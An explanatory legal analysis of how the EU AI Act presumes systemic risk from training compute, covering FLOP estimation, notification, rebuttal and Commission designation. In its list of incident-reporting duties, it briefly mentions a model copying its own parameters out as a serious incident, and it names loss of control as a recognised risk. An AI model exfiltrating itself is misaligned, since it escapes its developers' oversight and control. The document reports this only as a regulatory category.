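# Rebutting and overriding the EU AI Act's compute presumption of systemic risk

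## How the AI Act decides which models carry systemic risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications, and are stricter for riskier uses. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models on which many of those systems run. All providers of these models have some duties, and providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) have the heaviest.

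A model is usually classed as carrying systemic risk because its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten million billion billion elementary calculations. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable in existence. The provider can submit a rebuttal arguing that its model presents no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model whose training took fewer operations. In disputed cases, the decision depends on evidence about what the model can do and how widely people use it.

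### The terms in the Act

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can perform many distinct tasks competently, and can form part of a variety of other products. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping until they reach the market. Article 3 also defines the provider as the company or body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. The Act also covers providers outside the EU.

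This wording gives a company little to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative test, which a model passes if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The test can mislead. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes but is not a general-purpose model, because it can only perform the narrow task of transcribing speech. The compute threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher than the one in this test.

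Under point 64, a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities are at least equal to those that the leading general-purpose models have shown. Because this is a comparison with the best models of the day, the European Commission expects the required level to change. If two models with identical abilities come out two years apart, one can meet the definition while the other does not. The definition contains no score, list of dangerous skills or date. It also leaves open how many models make up the most advanced group, and whether a model must match them in every field or only in one. It does not measure danger as such, so a model with a worrying skill may lack high-impact capabilities in the legal sense because the leading models are well ahead of it.

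The 10^25 threshold, by contrast, stays fixed until the Commission amends it. As developers train larger and better models, more of the models above the threshold will fall short of the best, and the presumption will become a less reliable indicator of whether those models meet the definition.

Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach (how widely businesses and end users use them) or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

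The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission infers from the word "specific" that a model without those capabilities presents no systemic risk, which is why a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The word is harder to reconcile with the rules on designation. Under Article 51 the Commission may designate a model for its capabilities or for an equivalent *impact*, and a moderately capable model with a very large number of users might have the impact without the capabilities.

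### Who decides

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, alone enforces the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office is the Commission department that does this work, and under Article 3(47) any reference to it in the Act means the Commission. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that the panel thinks should be classed as carrying systemic risk.

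The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Staffing limits what the Commission can do in practice. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, a few days before the Commission's powers took effect.

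### Two ways into the class

Under Article 51(1), a model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Under point (a), it must have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators must judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the European Commission must decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users. The Commission has explained that point (b) is meant to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones.

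The compute threshold appears only in paragraph 2 and applies only to point (a). The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the capabilities themselves remain the condition for being in the class. Rebuttal is therefore possible, since a particular model can exceed the threshold without having those capabilities.

The compute presumption can also miss models that carry systemic risk. On the wording of point (a), a model below the threshold that matches the best models is a systemic-risk model without any presumption or decision. But its provider may not have to report it, because the European Commission takes the view that, until it adds other benchmarks or thresholds by delegated act, only two events trigger the duty to notify it: a model reaches the compute threshold, or another company makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already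 has high-impact capabilities. Designation is therefore the realistic way to bring a small but very capable model under the systemic-risk rules.

The Act's preamble describes training compute as a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities. It also notes that developers allocate compute before training starts, so a provider can know in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold. A benchmark score, by contrast, cannot be measured until there is a model to test, and it depends on how testers run the test. In explaining its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach at present.

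Article 52 sets out the procedure. The scheme below shows where a provider can contest the presumption and where the Commission can bypass the threshold.

| Position of the model | Basis for the class | What can change the result | When the added duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption, Article 51(2) | **Contest:** the provider sends arguments with its notification, Article 52(2) | From the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the arguments |
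| Above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has accepted the provider's arguments | None; the model is outside the class | The Commission can revisit its acceptance if the facts change or the information was wrong, or designate the model under Annex XIII | Not after the provider learns of the acceptance, unless a new decision follows |
| At or below 10^25 FLOP | Designation, Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | **Bypass:** the Commission applies the Annex XIII criteria; the provider can request reassessment after six months at the earliest | From the moment the provider learns of the decision |
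| Above 10^25 FLOP, but the provider failed to notify | Designation, Article 52(1) | The Commission acts on what it has found out by itself | From the moment the model met the condition |

Timing favours the Commission in the first row, because a provider above the threshold carries the full duties while it argues its case and gets relief only if the Commission agrees. It favours the provider in the third row, because a provider below the threshold has no added duties until the Commission designates its model, unless the model already meets point (a). In the second row, both procedures can apply to the same model. A provider may win its rebuttal on capabilities and still face designation later, for instance because the model has since gained a great many users.

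### What is at stake for a provider

Under *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, maintain a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

*Article 55* adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
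- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters among them, as well as a case in which a model copies its own parameters out.
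- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure on which the model runs.

These duties last for the whole life of a model, which the European Commission interprets as starting with the large pre-training run, well before release. A provider therefore cannot meet them with one round of tests at launch, and meeting them well does not take its model out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission rejects the argument that a model presents no systemic risk because its provider has already put safeguards in place, since it sees safeguards as a way to manage a risk that still exists.

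Classification as a systemic-risk model also removes two exemptions for open-source models. The first, in Article 53, exempts a provider from the documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on use. The second exempts a provider outside the EU that meets the same conditions from appointing a representative in the EU. Open-source providers must produce a copyright policy and a training summary whether or not their model is classified as a systemic-risk model.

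Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. Grounds include breaching the Act, refusing to supply information and refusing to give access to a model for evaluation. The provider has a right to be heard beforehand, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same limits apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but providers of models with systemic risk have more duties that they can breach.

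The Commission can also require a provider to take measures against a risk, up to recalling the model from the market, which may cost the provider more than a fine. On 11 September 2026, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

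### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models, including those of Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals and designate models since the same day, but its powers to demand information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines only began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties.

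The EU amended the Act a few days before enforcement began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Article 101. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks amended passages, and Articles 51 and 52 have no marks. The definitions of general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are also unchanged since 2024.

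The Omnibus did change some of the surrounding provisions. It widened the AI Office's sole competence over AI systems, which now covers, with some exceptions, systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot will therefore often deal with one supervisor. A new paragraph in Article 64 provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the budget, but gives no figure. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice for general-purpose models general validity across the EU. Providers can still use such a code to demonstrate compliance, but the passage on general validity in the 2025 guidelines is out of date. The guidelines' account of classification, rebuttal and designation rests on articles that the Omnibus did not change.

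## Counting training compute and notifying the Commission

Providers estimate for themselves the training compute that determines whether the presumption applies. In the annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes two methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. A provider may use either, or a method of its own, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainties.

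### Estimating from the architecture

A language model learns from tokens (words or parts of words) by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Each token requires a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), put the cost of a forward pass at about two operations per parameter and that of a backward pass at about four. Together they give the formula in the guidelines:

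Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute threshold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, is well above the threshold. Erben and colleagues used the same formula to put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, since 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. A model of this size crosses the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of that total.

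The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more than the formula does. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues count only those active parameters.

### Estimating from the hardware

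The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is well below 100% because data takes time to move through a chip's memory and some calculations have to wait for others. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

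In one example, the European Commission estimates the training compute of an image model that used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. It assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP.

Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the chips could have performed at most 6.2 × 10^25 operations at the Commission's figure for peak speed. Assuming 35% utilisation, training used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation and 3.7 × 10^25 at 60%, so it exceeds the threshold throughout the usual range.

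The two methods can disagree by more than the Commission's margin. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its architecture could therefore come out at 1.1 × 10^25 from hardware records, and the provider's choice of method would decide whether it has to notify. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The guidelines don't require either step. The choice of method makes no difference for a model several times above the threshold.

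### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to *cumulative* compute. The Act's preamble says this includes compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the large initial run that builds general abilities, and fine-tuning is further training for particular tasks or behaviour. On this basis, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

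| Activity | Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | All compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Repeating calculations to save memory |
| Synthetic data (training data that a model generates) | Generating data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, the "parent") | Training the new model, and generating private data for it | Training the parent |
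| Merging (combining the parameters of several models) | The compute behind all the parameters that go into the merged model | No specific exception |
| Auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No specific rule | Training the auxiliary model |
| Research and testing | No specific rule | Exploratory research, failed experiments, evaluations |

Providers must count the compute used to generate some discarded synthetic data, but not all of it. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. If an experiment in generating data fails and the provider throws away the results, it need not count the compute used for that experiment.

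Erben and colleagues would count some of this compute differently. Under their test, a computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Ordinary synthetic data fails the test because another developer could reuse it, although they acknowledge that the preamble lists it as part of training compute. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component because combining models does not multiply their capabilities, but they concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

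### When another company modifies a model

If the original provider keeps training a model after release, the added compute counts toward the same total. Another company that modifies the model may become a provider itself. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

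For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the compute threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune this model with example answers, or 1% of the pre-training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an unusually large share of compute, about 20% of the total, on the later stages of training its reasoning model R1. That is a quarter of the compute used in the earlier stages, so it would still have been below one third if another company had done the later training. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

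A modifier often does not know the original model's training compute. If it cannot estimate it either, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the compute threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This can be much stricter than the main test, which uses a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the main test's limit would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as high.

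Under the rules on existing parameters, the presumption can also apply to a company that modifies a model whose training compute was below the threshold. If a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, the addition is more than a third of the original compute and the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would then appear to apply to the modifier, even though neither company performed 10^25 operations.

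### Notifying before the training run

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers will normally know before the model meets the requirement, because the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify then.

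If the estimate is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must track its actual and expected compute use for the rest of the model's life. For example, a model might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP up to its release and another 1.5 × 10^24 in later updates. The duty to notify would then arise after release, as soon as the provider knew the updates would take the total past 10^25.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The Commission takes this to include, in particular, the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of the estimation method, including any approximations. The estimate can be less accurate than two figures suggest, because the rules allow a 30% margin of error. The true value in this example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's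 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must file through EU SEND, an online platform for confidential documents.

Erben and colleagues wanted notifications to include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture. With those details, the AI Office could recalculate the total by both methods. The Commission's list does not mention these details separately, but a provider can hardly describe its method without giving some of them.

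The duty can therefore arise before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts that it will cross the threshold, and large runs usually last two to four months. So the AI Office may hear of a model months before anyone can measure what it can do. Erben and colleagues warn that such early notice may be of limited use for assessing risk, and recommend further submissions when training ends and when the model is final. The provider submits any arguments against the classification with the notification, so those arguments may have to rest on forecasts.

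### Why lawmakers chose compute

No test of capabilities could work at that stage, which is a large part of the case for compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was a useful measure for regulators because it is related to capabilities at the frontier. In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, list four advantages: compute tracks capabilities, developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost.

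The evidence linking training compute to capabilities is strongest for pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which models from larger training runs predicted the next token better. They add that developers increased training compute by eight orders of magnitude over the past decade, while language models gained a wide range of new abilities. Compute is also linked to cost, which suits a law that places its heaviest duties on a few companies, since a developer that can pay for a large training run can usually also pay for evaluations and security.

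Outside checks are harder than this list suggests. In principle, a regulator can verify a hardware estimate without seeing the model's design or data, for instance by using records from the cloud company that supplied the chips. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission obtain those records. They expect comprehensive checks to need further legislation or international agreements, especially to find training runs that a provider has not declared.

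Outsiders without such records often have to infer a model's training compute from other evidence. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of 33 models that it believes to be above the threshold, but rates its estimates as "high-precision" for only 9 of them. For several others it infers the compute from benchmark scores, using capabilities as a proxy for compute. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

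### Why the link with capabilities has weakened

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better data, architectures and training methods. If every developer became more efficient at the same rate, the largest training runs would still produce the best models, and compute would still be a good guide to which models are the most advanced. Compute becomes a less reliable guide when some developers are more efficient than others.

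Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may show that a developer can be far above the threshold without a matching lead in capabilities, though one model is weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, making it the largest training run Epoch knows of. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

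Reasoning at the time of use also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra compute to work through a problem before they reply. This improves their answers but does not count as training compute. Epoch AI did not try to infer o1's training compute from its benchmark scores, because the extra compute makes the two hard to compare.

The training that produces such abilities can also take little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues caution that small models seem to be less flexible across fields than larger ones. They read the evidence as showing that compute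 after pre-training correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single one. This matters because the AI Act leaves open whether a model must match the best models in every field or only in one.

The counting rules leave out some of the compute that contributes to a distilled model's abilities. Suppose a developer has trained a parent model with 500 billion parameters using 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The developer uses the parent to generate one trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. It then trains a new model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including those from the parent, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, because the rules don't count the compute used to train the parent.

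The Commission has a reason not to count the parent's training compute. One parent can have many descendants, and if its full compute counted towards each of them, even a weak descendant would exceed the threshold. Nobody has a reliable way to work out what share of the parent's training a descendant has inherited, and Erben and colleagues see the same problem with other auxiliary models. But if the parent's compute is left out, some models below the threshold may be much more capable than one would expect from their compute totals.

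Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment. They think other techniques need a large amount of pre-training to work well. If that is right, low total compute is fairly good evidence that a model lacks broad frontier capabilities, with distillation as the main exception, while high total compute shows only that the developer had the means to build a model with those capabilities. In 2025 they found no sign that developers had stopped scaling up and were only refining old base models, a shift they think would make compute thresholds useless. But they admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, because they had not foreseen how much compute DeepSeek would move to the later stages of training.

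### How many models are above the threshold

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Epoch AI's independent list, an estimate from about mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from GPT-4 to Grok-3, and 22 others that Epoch AI thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. Epoch AI counts different releases built on the same large training run as one model, much as the Commission does when they come from the same provider. Unlike the Act, the list covers models whether or not they are on the EU market.

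The number is almost certainly higher in December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in the median case, about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. These models would all have more than ten times the EU's threshold compute, and models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would add to the total.

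Forecasts of how many models will exceed the threshold itself vary more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 had confidence intervals running from 25 models to about 2,000. They think compute thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Epoch AI's count was already above that range in mid-2025.

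A run of this size is no longer unusual for the largest companies. In December 2025, Lee calculated that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs every month.

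## How a provider contests the presumption

As training runs above the compute threshold become more common, the presumption will cover more models that are well behind the best. Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a provider submit with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," its model presents no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that don't meet this standard, and the model then remains classified as having systemic risk.

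The Act does not specify a form for the arguments, a deadline for the decision, or the effects of an acceptance. The Commission filled most of these gaps in paragraphs 33 to 42 of its 2025 guidelines. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines. It reports that the draft did not cover notification in detail and that the final text explains much more about contesting the classification. Companies that answered the public consultation in spring 2025 therefore had little chance to comment on the test they would face.

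### Two different claims

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a provider can argue that the presumption is wrong because its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it does not match the most advanced models. The provider can also argue that the model has those capabilities but "does not present systemic risks for other reasons".

The second claim fits the wording of Article 52(2) better. The Article covers a model that "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, the provider concedes the capabilities and disputes only the risk. The first claim rests on the European Commission's inference from the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. Even so, the Commission gives the first claim most of the space in its guidelines and rules out the most obvious argument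 for the second.

### Showing that the model is not among the most advanced

The provider has to supply the evidence for the first claim. The European Commission will ask whether the provider has presented well-substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This phrase comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, and does not appear in Article 52. The test is milder than the Article in that a provider can cast doubt on the presumption without proving the opposite, but stricter in that the doubt has to be obvious. If a model scored below the leading models on six benchmarks and level with them on four, an expert might well doubt that it belongs in the top group, but the doubt would hardly be manifest, and the provider would probably lose.

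A post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and notes that the Commission has a lot of leeway in deciding which models count as the most advanced.

In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to include what they know at the time about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results. It "strongly" advises them to add anything else that may be relevant to its capabilities, and gives several examples.

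| Evidence | Status in the guidelines | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results, achieved or forecast | Providers should include them | They allow a direct comparison with the leading models |
| Architecture | Strongly advised | An older or less efficient design gets less capability from the same compute |
| Number of parameters and of training examples | Strongly advised | A model that is too large for its data, or too small, wastes some of its compute |
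| Data curation and processing | Strongly advised | Poor or narrow data limit what a model can learn |
| Training techniques | Strongly advised | A model without later training in reasoning is likely to be weaker at mathematics and programming |
| Input and output modalities (text, images, sound and so on) | Strongly advised | A model that only produces images usually has a narrower range of abilities than one that produces language |
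| Expected tool use | Strongly advised | With a search engine or a program for running code, a model can do things it cannot do alone |
| Expected context length (how much material the model can take in at once) | Strongly advised | A short context rules out some long documents and long tasks |

Many of these details can also count against the provider. An efficient architecture or carefully selected data suggests that the model is more capable than its compute alone would indicate. Omitting such details is risky, because the Commission can reverse an acceptance that was based on substantially incomplete information.

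Before pre-training starts, the provider has to forecast the full model's scores. The guidelines mention scaling analyses as a basis. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the planned size. The curve can miss abilities that later training adds. In Erben and colleagues' study, for example, the small model gained skill in mathematics from a little fine-tuning. A forecast that ignores later training may be too low, and a provider that relies on it may have to reopen its case after fine-tuning.

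The European Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which puts early notifiers at a disadvantage. Suppose a provider notifies in January and forecasts a score of 70% on a benchmark where the best models score 72%. It plans to release the model in August, when the best might score 85%. The model would be clearly behind at release, but in January its forecast score nearly matches the leaders. The provider cannot delay notification until August, because it must notify within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold.

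The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a better case than one trained with 5 × 10^26. This is usually reasonable, since a very large training run is some evidence of a strong model. It works badly for a provider that used its compute inefficiently. Such a provider has good grounds for a rebuttal, but the more compute it wasted, the more its total counts against it. It would need benchmark evidence strong enough to outweigh the total, and the guidelines do not specify how strong.

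### Arguing that a very capable model presents no systemic risk

The European Commission does not let the provider of a leading model rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, whether they already exist or are only planned. Such safeguards might include training the model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, or adding filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. In the Commission's view, the risk remains despite these safeguards, but the provider can count them towards its duties under Article 55.

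This position also has a practical basis, because the duties help keep the safeguards in place. If good safeguards took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to test them or to report serious incidents when they fail. And if the provider publishes the model's parameters, users can remove many safeguards.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that a model belongs in the class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, the class would include any model among the most advanced, even one that presented no such risk, for example because it had "near-perfect guardrails". The Commission excludes this kind of argument.

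The Act's text supports both readings. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an effective guardrail lowers the probability. Article 52(2), read literally, would also be pointless if high-impact capabilities always implied systemic risk. But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate systemic risks, which suggests that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk because of a risk its provider is already controlling.

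Two recitals (numbered paragraphs of the preamble) also favour the Commission. Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Under *Recital 112*, also reproduced by the firm, the presumption for a model above the threshold extends to systemic risk itself. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

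In practice the two readings differ less than they seem to, because in either case Article 52(3) requires the provider to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The main difference is whether the provider can use guardrails to show this. The Commission has the better argument here, because by next year users may have found ways around guardrails that are nearly perfect today. The readings also differ on timing. If a model without systemic risk was never in the class, its provider could dispute that the duties applied before the Commission accepted its arguments.

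Some arguments for the second claim do not depend on safeguards. A provider might show that its model matches the best models only in fairly harmless fields. A useful checklist is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of measures that experts drew up in 2025 to help providers comply with the Act. As Hacker and colleagues explain, it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An image generator that makes excellent pictures but cannot write code would avoid some of these, though its realistic fakes could still help someone to manipulate voters. Ruling out all four may not be enough, because the Code also requires providers to consider other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

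A provider might also argue that its model adds no significant risk beyond what weaker models already present. Whether this works depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think can have three meanings:

- **A category of risk.** If a whole category, such as bioterrorism, has to be specific to the most advanced models, few risks qualify, because older models present the same categories.
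- **A level of risk.** A risk qualifies if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.
- **A shared capability.** A risk qualifies if it stems from something the most advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too. Generating text would be enough, so the definition could cover large-scale discrimination and false information.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second meaning prevails. Under that meaning, the provider could test its claim by comparing how much its model and an older one each help a novice with a dangerous task. A finding of no difference would support the claim. It would also suggest that the model is not among the most advanced in that field, so the evidence for the two claims overlaps.

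The definition also requires that the risk can spread at scale along the value chain. A company that runs a model only for itself could argue that nobody else builds on it. But the European Commission considers a model used only internally to be on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. And if only the company's access restrictions stop the model from spreading, the Commission may see them as another mitigation.

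A safeguard can be hard to distinguish from a characteristic of the model. If a provider removes virology papers from the training data, the model may never acquire the knowledge that a safeguard would otherwise have to protect. The guidelines list data curation as evidence about capabilities, so the provider could use the filtering to support its first claim, but the Commission could call it a mitigation. The guidelines contain no test for separating the two.

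### How the Commission decides

The European Commission assesses the arguments under its own Rules of Procedure and the general principles of EU law. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the provider the right to respond and to see its file. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

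Access to the file is especially important here because whether a model ranks among the most advanced depends on what other companies' models can do. Some of the evidence may be competitors' confidential test results, and the right of access is limited by the need to protect business secrets.

A company facing a fine has more detailed guarantees. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. As a rule, a limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can also see the documents in the European Commission's file without redactions, provided they do not pass them on to the company. But the regulation covers only fines and the Commission's own evaluations of models. For rebuttals, the guidelines set no minimum response time and make no special arrangement for outside experts.

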